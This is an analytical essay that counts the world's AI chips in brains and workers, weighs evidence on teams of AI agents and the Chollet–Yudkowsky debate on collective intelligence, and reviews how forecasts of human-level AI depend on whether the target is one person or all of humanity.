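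That figure is very uncertain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating it. The method he trusts most starts from the brain's parts. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. Each passes on a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, and reproducing the effect of one signal might take 1 to 100 operations. Multiplying these ranges gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

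Another method scales up from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate. In 1998 Hans Moravec estimated the computing needed to do the retina's work and multiplied it by 100,000, roughly the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's, which gave about 10¹⁴ operations a second. A third method sets an upper limit based on the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for roughly 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second, so it cannot perform more operations than that if every operation erases at least one bit. The last method, which Carlsmith discusses only briefly, uses the amount of information that travels between parts of the brain.

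Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent. Both judgements assume enough memory and the right software, which he says may be very hard to create. One researcher who simulated a brain would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its synapses. That is the memory of about 125,000 H100s, although by Carlsmith's central estimate a single H100 performs enough operations for two brains. An AI does not have to store a copy of anyone's synapses, but the example shows that counting only operations can greatly underestimate the hardware needed.

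### The world's AI chips, counted in brains

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures the world's AI hardware in *H100-equivalents*, dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an H100 chip. An 8-bit operation is arithmetic on low-precision numbers, which are precise enough for most AI work. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* rates an H100 at about 2 × 10¹⁵ of these operations per second.

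Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) implies that chip makers had sold about 12 million H100-equivalents by the middle of 2025. In November 2026 Epoch estimated that the stock had grown 2.6-fold over the following year, to roughly 31 million, or 6 × 10²² operations a second. Matching eight billion brains at 10¹⁵ operations a second each would take 8 × 10²⁴. The table shows how much this comparison depends on the figure for one brain. Its last column assumes that the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year.

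| Operations a second per brain | Brains the chips of mid-2026 could run | Year the stock reaches 8 billion brains |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 6.2 billion | 2026 |
| 10¹⁵ | 62 million | 2031 |
| 10¹⁷ | 620,000 | 2036 |
| 10²¹ | 62 | 2046 |

By Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power, the world's AI chips have less than 1 per cent of the computing power of all human brains combined. Because the stock of chips is growing exponentially, a hundredfold error in that estimate would move the date when they match humanity by only about five years.

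The growth may not last that long. The largest cloud companies have raised their spending by about 70 per cent a year, and Epoch AI expected the industry's total to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. Five more years of 70 per cent growth would bring it to about $14 trillion a year. Epoch AI thinks the leading developers could sustain their even faster growth only if AI dramatically sped up the whole economy.

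The table also includes chips that are not running. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, perhaps 12 to 16 million were in operation. No single developer controls more than a fraction of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives OpenAI about 1.7 million at that date, the largest share of any AI laboratory and enough to match 3.5 million brains at 10¹⁵ operations each.

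### The same chips, counted in workers

Existing AI systems do not simulate brains, so a more direct method is to estimate how much work the chips can do. Language models produce text in *tokens*, which average about three-quarters of an English word. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce running a large open model called Kimi K2.6. These chips provided about 40 per cent of all AI computing power at the end of 2025.

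| Text the model reads before producing 1,000 tokens | Tokens a second, all chips together | Simultaneous users at 35 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million |

The chip does more work for each new token as the text gets longer, because it has to reread its record of everything earlier. Any count of AI workers therefore depends on what they are doing, since a chatbot answering a short question is like the first row and an agent in the middle of a large software project is like the last.

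Converting tokens into workers requires an assumption about how many tokens one worker represents. Suppose the chips produce 6 billion tokens a second. A person talking without a break produces about 200 tokens a minute, so the chips would equal 1.8 billion such people. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's employees each use about a million output tokens of AI a day, and at that rate the chips would equal 520 million workers. Some engineers at Apple may spend $300 a day on tokens, which would buy about 25 million tokens from Kimi, and at that rate the chips would equal 21 million workers. Using the shortest and longest texts in the table widens the range to between 1.7 million and 6 billion workers.

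Counting finished tasks can give an even higher number. On OpenAI's test of professional tasks, GPT-5.2 worked 11 times as fast as the professionals, and a machine can work all 168 hours of the week instead of 40. If each of the 170 million simultaneous users were an agent working at that speed all week, they would do as much as nearly eight billion full-time workers. This estimate applies one model's speed to another and covers only tasks that the model completes acceptably. An agent that fails at half its assignments is worth less than half a worker, because someone has to check its work to find the failures.

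The text-based counts are much higher than the brain count mainly because a model does far less computing per word than Carlsmith's estimate allows for a brain. Kimi uses 32 billion parameters for each token and about two operations per parameter, so writing 35 tokens a second takes about 2 × 10¹² operations a second, excluding the computing needed to handle earlier text. That is roughly 450 times less than Carlsmith's 10¹⁵. A brain also sees, hears, balances and moves a body. *There Will Never Be Enough Compute*, by mithils3, puts a person's eyesight at 1.9 million tokens a second. At that rate, all the tokens Google processes would cover the vision of about 650 people, although as speech they would cover some 360 million.

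The counts also grow at different rates. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year while raw computing grew 2.6 times, because the newest chips have more and faster memory and better links between them. The estimate assumes that each agent keeps 262,000 tokens of earlier text available. The best of these chips reached only about half the calculated speed when running a real model, according to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Artificial Analysis avoids some of this uncertainty by measuring how many coding agents a system can actually run at once per megawatt. This measurement doesn't show what a million such agents could do together.

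### What teams of agents have done

Two mathematical projects from autumn 2026 are the best evidence that many agents can produce a large result together. Both used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In September Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents under one researcher had written in 11 days. In October Axiom Math announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Dozens of agents, directed by Axiom's staff, took 24 days to write the checked version and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. A team led by Georges Gonthier had taken six years to check one important part of the classification, the odd-order theorem, finishing in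 2012.

These jobs suit a team unusually well. Mathematicians had already found the proofs and divided them into thousands of smaller statements, so agents could work on different statements at once. Lean rejected any faulty step, which kept one agent's mistake from spreading unnoticed into the others' work. Most human projects have neither advantage. The teams also had dozens of members, so their success is little evidence of what would happen with millions.

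In controlled experiments, the benefit of extra attempts depends heavily on the type of task. *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 study by Bradley Brown and colleagues, tested one model repeatedly on the same problems. On a set of software repairs, the model solved 15.9 per cent with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, it produced at least one correct repair for 56 per cent, and a program's own tests can identify the correct one. On mathematics problems without an automatic checker, choosing the most common answer stopped improving results after several hundred attempts, even though further attempts kept producing correct answers.

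*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, published by Yubin Kim and colleagues in December 2025, tested teams of AI agents against single agents, using 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. Teams and single agents had the same tools and similar computing budgets. On financial analysis, a team in which one agent divided up the work and checked it scored about 81 per cent higher than a single agent. On a planning task set in a game, where every step depends on the one before, every team structure scored 39 to 70 per cent lower than the single agent. The agents used much of their budget on messages to one another and had less left for the problem. Better models may waste less of their budget this way, but a team also has less room to improve on a single agent that already does well. The study found that extra agents rarely helped once a single agent succeeded about 45 per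 cent of the time.

Teams of AI agents can look better than they are when they use more computing than the single agent they are compared with. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that a team of Claude agents scored 90 per cent higher than a single agent on its internal research test, but the team used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent typically does. On a related web-search test, the number of tokens used explained 80 per cent of the differences in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from the extra computing rather than the division of labour.

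### Shared mistakes, messages and waiting

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which limits what they gain by checking or outvoting one another. Suppose *n* agents each estimate a quantity, and the correlation between any two agents' errors is *ρ*. Averaging their estimates reduces the error as much as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent estimates would. If *ρ* is 0.1, a million agents are worth about 10 independent ones, and if *ρ* is 0.5 they are worth 2. Using different models helps less than one might hope. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that on one collection of tests, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If a question has four options, independent errors would coincide only a third of the time. People share errors too, but humanity has more variety to draw on than a data centre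 running one set of weights.

Shared errors do little harm when agents do different parts of a job, but those agents then need to communicate. Ten agents form 45 pairs, a thousand form about half a million, and eight billion form about 3 × 10¹⁹, which is too many for every agent to talk to every other. Human organisations solve this with managers, departments and prices, which pass on only a small part of what people know. A population of AIs would need something similar, even if its members could exchange whole documents in under a second.

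Adding agents also cannot speed up some work. If a share *s* of a project has to happen in sequence, extra agents can make the whole project at most 1/*s* times as fast. A drug project that spends a fifth of its time waiting for animals and patients to respond can run at most five times as fast.

In AI research, the experiments are computations, so agents and their experiments compete for the same chips. In 2025, OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between research and serving its users. A company that used all its chips to run agents would have none left for experiments, but every count of agents in the previous pages assumes that they get all the chips.

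### Chollet and Yudkowsky on brains and civilisation

François Chollet thinks most human ability lies outside individual brains, in language, books, tools and institutions, so adding up brains measures the wrong thing. He made this claim in a 2017 essay arguing that an intelligence explosion is impossible. People 10,000 years ago had much the same brains as people now, yet even the cleverest could not have read, calculated or built a radio. Chollet describes brains as "modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves", in a summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*.

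He also argued that a brain alone does not produce human intelligence, since children who grow up without human contact never fully acquire language. People with exceptionally high IQs do not usually solve the world's great problems or gain much power, which suggests to him that their surroundings limit them more than their brains do. On this view, a single AI could not design a better AI, just as a single person could not, because it took a civilisation to design the first one. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes Ramez Naam as saying that intelligences greater than any individual already exist and already drive science forward.

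Eliezer Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017) answers Chollet almost line by line. Its main objection is that many of Chollet's arguments would also show that people cannot be much more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also depend on their environment, and the cleverest chimpanzee has little more power than the rest, yet humans reached the Moon. The small differences between people are therefore weak evidence about what a very different kind of mind could do.

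Yudkowsky's favourite example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go in 2017 by playing against itself. No human could reinvent Go strategy alone and then beat the champions, because players depend on centuries of recorded games and on strong opponents. AlphaGo Zero had neither, and it passed the best human play within three days. So for at least one activity, a single system did not need the knowledge civilisation had accumulated.

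Go is a favourable case, however, because a program that knows the rules can play unlimited games against itself and find out at once who won. It couldn't find out whether a drug works that way, even if it knew chemistry. Yudkowsky replies that nobody has shown where self-teaching has to stop, and that humanity had no outside teacher either. But humanity took tens of thousands of years and learned through feedback from its environment. How quickly a machine could do the same depends on how much of that learning it could get from simulation and existing records.

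Yudkowsky also uses Kasparov's victory over the internet crowd to argue that human brains combine poorly, because speech is slow and each new person has to learn everything from the beginning. He thinks a machine that could copy knowledge directly and work through fast internal links would avoid most of this waste. If so, matching humanity would take far fewer than eight billion copies. But the copies might combine poorly too, and Kasparov had learned from the recorded games of earlier masters, so his win was not the work of one brain alone.

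Yudkowsky accepts that bottlenecks slow research but disputes how much. He guessed that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster, but had ordinary computers for their experiments, might make progress 50 times as fast. By the rule about sequential work, this implies that only about 2 per cent of current research time goes to things faster thought cannot shorten. If the true share is 20 per cent, the gain falls to about five times. Chollet thought scientific progress had been roughly linear despite a growing number of scientists. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent history, but blamed bureaucracy.

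Windows on Theory's *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) partly agrees with both men. It agrees with Chollet that the most influential people rarely owed their influence to intelligence alone, but argues that technology whose behaviour nobody can fully predict is still a reason for alarm.

Chollet has the better account of where human ability came from, but that doesn't settle what an AI can do now. His example of a clever child raised in the jungle describes a mind cut off from civilisation, whereas language models are trained on much of civilisation's writing. The counting argument still needs correcting for his point, because eight billion brains' worth of computing matches humanity only if it comes with what humanity has learned and some means of learning more.

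### How groups accumulate knowledge

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gathered much of the evidence for this in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*. He argues that people owe their dominance to *cumulative culture*, in which each generation copies skills from the last and adds small improvements, until the group has techniques no member could have invented alone.

One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which crossed Australia in 1860 and 1861. When their supplies ran out, the explorers copied the local Yandruwandha people in eating nardoo, a fern. They missed the part of the preparation that removes a substance that destroys vitamin B1, and they grew weaker although they ate large amounts. Burke and Wills died. John King, the only one of their party to survive, did so because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers were intelligent, well equipped and desperate,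 but they could not work out in a few months what the Yandruwandha had learned over many generations.

Groups can also lose knowledge. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older Inuit in an isolated part of north-west Greenland. The survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows and arrows, and did without them for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them these skills. Henrich draws a similar lesson from Tasmania, where rising seas cut off a few thousand people from the mainland and their toolkit became simpler over the following millennia. Some archaeologists dispute that case, because the Tasmanians may have stopped making some tools that were no longer worth the effort.

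Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues ran an experiment to test the effect of a group's connections. Participants had to reproduce an image with unfamiliar editing software and then leave instructions for the next generation of participants. Some could learn from one predecessor and others from five. After ten generations, the least skilled person with five teachers did better than the most skilled person with one. The learners combined techniques from different teachers, which only helps if the teachers know different things.

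AI copies have some of these advantages to an extreme degree. They can read one another's notes instantly, and they can't lose a skill such as kayak building to an epidemic. In a Lean project, cumulative culture is fast because every agent can build on a statement as soon as the computer has checked it. But copies with the same weights lack variety, so ten thousand of them are closer to one teacher than to ten thousand, unless they have had different experiences and kept a record of them.

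Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that when they trained each generation of a model on text from the previous one, rare patterns disappeared first and the output eventually became nonsense. Later experiments avoided this by keeping the original human data in the training set. Using a checker to remove bad examples before the next model learns from them also helps. A population of AIs could therefore build up its own mathematics more easily than its own history or law, because mathematics is easier to check.

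*Limits to Learning* applies Henrich's ideas to AI and concludes that data fundamentally limits intelligence, whatever it runs on. This is plausible for subjects in which evidence comes from the world, but much less so for mathematics, given Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Libraries, markets and agents

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans take the cultural argument further in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025). They argue that these models belong with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that many others have gathered, and that thinking of the models as minds is a mistake. A market is not a person, but a market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number. A language model similarly condenses an enormous amount of human writing into a form that people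 can query.

If that is right, the third premise of the counting argument fails. A million copies of a library hold no more knowledge than one, although they let more people read at once. In the same way, extra copies of a model would make humanity's existing knowledge easier to use without adding to it.

Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, had earlier evidence for part of this view. In 2023 she, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy asked people and language models how to draw a circle without a compass. The choices included a ruler, which people associate with drawing, and a teapot, which has a round base to trace. Children and adults mostly chose the teapot. Most of the models chose it less often, though they did well when asked only which objects usually go together. The researchers concluded that the models were good at passing on what people already know and weaker at finding new uses for it.

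Models have changed a great deal since then. Agents now work out the rules of unfamiliar games, write and test programs, and search for proofs for days at a time, none of which a library can do. A defender of the cultural view can correctly answer that people supplied the conjecture, the mathematical background and some of the direction. But a human mathematician also gets most of these from others, so having absorbed a culture doesn't distinguish a model from a person.

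The two descriptions are also compatible. A company is a social technology, and it acts, plans and sometimes invents things. A trained model can store much of what people have written and also take actions that change what there is to know. Farrell and his co-authors rightly point out how much of the system's ability comes from people who keep adding to the store. Scientists still run the experiments, clients say what they want, and users report what went wrong.

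A fair test of the counting argument would be to give a large population of agents a laboratory and a field of research, stop all new human contributions for five years, and see whether the agents at the end can do things that those at the start could not.

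## Forecasts for each target

Forecasters of human-level AI rarely say whether a machine has to match one person or humanity as a whole, and small changes in wording can move the predicted date by decades.

### Every task or every occupation

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked AI researchers nearly the same question in two ways and got dates 69 years apart. In October 2023 they surveyed people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied, 15 per cent of those contacted. One group of 1,714 gave dates for HLMI, when machines could outdo workers at every task. Another group of 774 gave dates for *full automation of labour*, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

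Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The answers are now three years old and are weak evidence of when either event will happen, but the gap between them still needs explaining. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) also reported a gap in the 2016 survey, whose respondents expected full automation in 122 years and HLMI in about 45.

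Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation group first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated, which may have brought hard cases to mind. Some people may have included physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. Others may have forecast adoption despite the instructions.

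The hard cases are a plausible explanation, because the slowest occupation sets the date for full automation and only one group had to name a slow occupation. Respondents to an earlier survey also expected the last few tasks to take a long time. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of paid human tasks machines could do. The median forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do 90 per cent of these tasks within 25 years and 99 per cent within 50, so going from 90 to 99 per cent would take another 25 years.

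The two groups may also have pictured different targets, because "every task" suggests one very capable machine working through a list, while "every occupation" suggests an entire economy, including its managers and miners. Taken literally, both phrases describe something close to the collective target, since machines that filled every job could also run the organisations.

The forecasts depended on how the question was asked, even when the definition of HLMI stayed the same. Half the respondents named the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability, and their 50 per cent date was 17 years away. The other half gave a probability for each of several years, which put the 50 per cent date 34 years away.

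### Newer surveys and how they have fared

AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers again in December 2024. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 and proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. Researchers may have misjudged their own field more than others. In 2023, they most often named jobs in computing and mathematics as among the last that AI would automate, ahead of jobs in science and healthcare.

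The Forecasting Research Institute runs a newer survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the first results, from November 2025, the average expert gave a 23 per cent chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and finds cures for cancer. No single person does all of these, so the scenario describes something like the composite expert.

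Todd, a writer on AI who is a member of the panel, checked its forecasts and others in October 2026.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd, higher than most of the panel) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
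| METR's 80 per cent time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it somewhat less. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. But most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

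AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) makes the optimists look less accurate. By September it had graded five well-known predictions and marked four as missed. The site selects the most prominent predictions and grades them against a deadline, so a prediction that comes true a few months late counts the same as one that never does. Todd's comparison is more useful for judging the pace of progress, while the Ledger's is more useful for deciding whether to plan around a particular executive's predicted date.

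### Metaculus's weak and strong AGI

Metaculus lists specific tests instead of using the word "every" in its two long-running questions, one about a "weakly general" AI system and one about a general system.

| Question | Requirement | Whose ability it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Pass a Turing test of the type used for the Loebner Prize's silver medal | An ordinary person |
| Weak | Score 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | An ordinary adult |
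| Weak | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages | A good school student |
| Weak | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | A practised player |
| Strong | Pass a two-hour Turing test, with images and audio, against judges trying to expose the machine | One person, in convincing detail |
| Strong | Assemble a complicated model car from written instructions | A patient hobbyist |
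| Strong | Score at least 75% in every MMLU subject and 90% on average | A composite expert |
| Strong | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | A very good programmer |

Both definitions require one unified system that can pass all four tests and do things such as explain its answers. A bright student who plays video games could meet the weak definition, but no one knows all 57 MMLU subjects well enough to meet the strong one. Yet that requirement, which would take a composite of experts, has proved one of the easier ones for machines, as their MMLU scores show. The model car and the long Turing test look harder for them, although many individuals can do what those tests require.

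The strong definition also requires a machine to match humans in both results, measured by MMLU, and behaviour, measured by the Turing test. A qualifying machine must therefore know 57 subjects but hide the breadth of its knowledge from the judges so that they take it for a human. Neither definition requires anything that people can only do together.

Somebody also has to run the tests for a question like this. The Loebner contest last took place in 2019, so a system could officially qualify long after it became able to. At the end of 2025, a combined estimate from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

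### Milestones in AI research

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, defines its milestones mainly by what AI can do for AI research.

| Milestone | Definition | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | The leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | The staff of one occupation |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | The best team in one field |
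| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | The composite expert |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Ahead of the best humans by twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | Far beyond the composite expert |

A SAR could miss the individual target, since it might excel at AI research and still be unable to count coffee mugs reliably. But in its own field it has to outperform a team, which is more than the individual target requires. None of the milestones refers to humanity as a whole.

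Whether a system meets the last definition can depend on who counts as a professional. Carlsen's record chess rating is 2,882. If the median professional is rated 2,500, a superintelligent player needs a rating of 2,882 + 2 × 382 = 3,646, which the best program of July 2020 had not reached. If the median is 2,600, the threshold falls to 3,446, which that program had already passed.

The group has moved its dates both later and earlier. *AI 2027* described superintelligence arriving in 2027. In December 2025 the project revised its model and moved the date to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* (2026). Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, then put the median date for an automated coder in mid-2032, with a 10 per cent chance that it would come after 2085. In April 2026 his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo moved his own median for that milestone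 from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). By August the group's dates had moved only slightly earlier (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

The largest revision came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predict that a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that a TED-AI will arrive before 2028. Before this update, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a SAR only even odds of arriving before 2029.

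Their main evidence is METR's study of AI research inside Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), by Mowshowitz, gives the central estimate as 1.9 times. Four-fifths of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is about 0.7, so AI's contribution alone would make progress 1.7 times as fast as before. In August, Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November at less than 4 per cent.

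The group then estimated the date of a SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date of a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend how much faster staff say AI makes their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend how much each gain on a general index of AI ability speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
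| Keep only the simulated futures in which AI's contribution reaches 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date partly because it allows for AI speeding up its own improvement, which most of the others leave out. The date is later when the group also requires the simulations to match a much smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026.

The methods agree closely, but they are not independent. Several rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures, and if Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the dates are too early. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the tasks AI completes reliably at OpenAI and Google are far shorter than these forecasts imply, and that the shortfall at OpenAI grew between June and October. Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company has not published comparable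 detail. The two sides could both be right about the companies they studied, and such data from Anthropic would be a good way to check.

Other forecasters have also moved their dates earlier. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that Sentinel, a group that forecasts global risks, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028.

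### Smarter than anyone, smarter than everyone

Elon Musk is unusual in giving a separate date for each target. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year or in 2027, and smarter than all of humanity by about 2030 or 2031. He had previously predicted earlier dates.

| When Musk spoke | Smarter than any one human | Smarter than all humans together |
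|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Within five years | No date |
| March 2024 | 2025 | 2029 |
| December 2024 | End of 2025 | Perhaps 2027 or 2028 |
| January 2026 | End of 2026 or 2027 | 2030 or 2031 |

AI Forecast Ledger marks the prediction for the end of 2025 as missed. Between March 2024 and January 2026, each of the two dates moved back by one or two years.

To test the first prediction, specialists in a hundred fields could each set a task from their own field and compete against the same AI system. If any of them reliably won, AI would not yet be smarter than every human. The 2026 date looks wrong by that standard, since METR found in November that models were still worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. If "smarter" instead means a higher average across many subjects, machines passed everyone some time ago. Testing the second prediction would require competing against organisations.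 An AI population would have to do better than the best aircraft company at designing an airliner, and do the same in many other industries.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said at a summit in India in February 2026 that more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them by the end of 2028. This claim is about total output, so it could come true without any machine outperforming the best specialists. It is hard to check because estimates of how many human workers today's chips can match range from under two million to several billion.

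Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, offers a better way to test such a claim. Her method is to ask how much the work would slow down if the humans, or the AIs, suddenly disappeared. She defines three thresholds for any sector of the economy:

- *Adequacy*: without humans, the machines can still make some progress, however slow.
- *Parity*: losing the AIs would slow the sector more than losing the humans.
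- *Supremacy*: the sector would produce more if the humans left, as in chess, where a human partner only costs a program time and money.

Farming has not reached the first threshold, because tractors need people to run them. Altman predicts something close to parity for all intellectual work. Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything from chip factories to power plants. Adequacy in production is nearly the same as the self-sufficiency standard for matching humanity. In April 2026 she thought AI research had not yet reached adequacy but would within a couple of years, and might reach parity a couple of years later. That would put parity in AI research alone at around 2030, later than Altman's date for all intellectual work. She wrote this before METR's study of Anthropic, which may have brought her dates forward.

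Cotra warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing its definition can double or triple the median forecast. She earlier defined AI research as fully automated if progress would slow by less than 25 per cent after the leading company fired all its technical staff. She calls that number arbitrary. A company could meet a 50 per cent limit much earlier.

### Multiplying ten conditions

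*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) gives a far later date because it sets a more demanding target. The paper was an entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. The contest's judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10 and 45 per cent. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable work, at roughly the cost of human labour or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean systems in large-scale use, including robots. They estimated the chance of ten conditions, each assuming the earlier ones had been met.

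| Condition, by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AIs can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running an AI costs under $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not stop progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
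| Wars do not stop progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not stop progress | 90% |
| Economic depressions do not stop progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The forecast is therefore compatible with optimism about AI's abilities. Sanders worked at OpenAI, and the pair thought it more likely than not that someone would invent the algorithms by 2043. Their forecast is low mostly because they doubted that AI would be cheap enough, learn fast enough, handle physical work and reach sufficient scale by then.

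The lowest probability, for cost, now looks the least accurate. They assumed that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate, though they allowed a wide margin around the computing an AGI would need. GPT-5.2 already did some professional tasks acceptably for less than 1 per cent of what the professionals cost. Raising each of the first three probabilities to 95 per cent increases the total to about 9 per cent. Also dropping the conditions about robots and mass production increases it to 32 per cent, but the forecast is then for something closer to cheap intellectual labour. Most of the remaining doubt is about politics, war and disease.

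Critics call this kind of argument the *multiple-stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky's term, because almost anything looks unlikely once someone divides it into enough steps. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50 per cent chance at each, and concluded that he had about a 2 per cent chance overall. Trump won the nomination the following year.

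The method fails partly because the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose AI development is equally likely to be easy, with a 90 per cent chance of passing each of ten steps, or hard, with a 30 per cent chance. The average chance for each step is 60 per cent, and multiplying ten of those together gives 0.6 per cent. But the true chance of passing all ten is half of 0.9¹⁰, or about 17 per cent. Each success is evidence that development is easy, so someone who conditioned correctly would raise the estimate from 60 per cent for the first step to 75 for the second and 84 for the third. People who estimate the steps one by one seldom raise their estimates that much. The method can also overlook other routes to the same result, such as AI that finds ways to do the work with far fewer chips.

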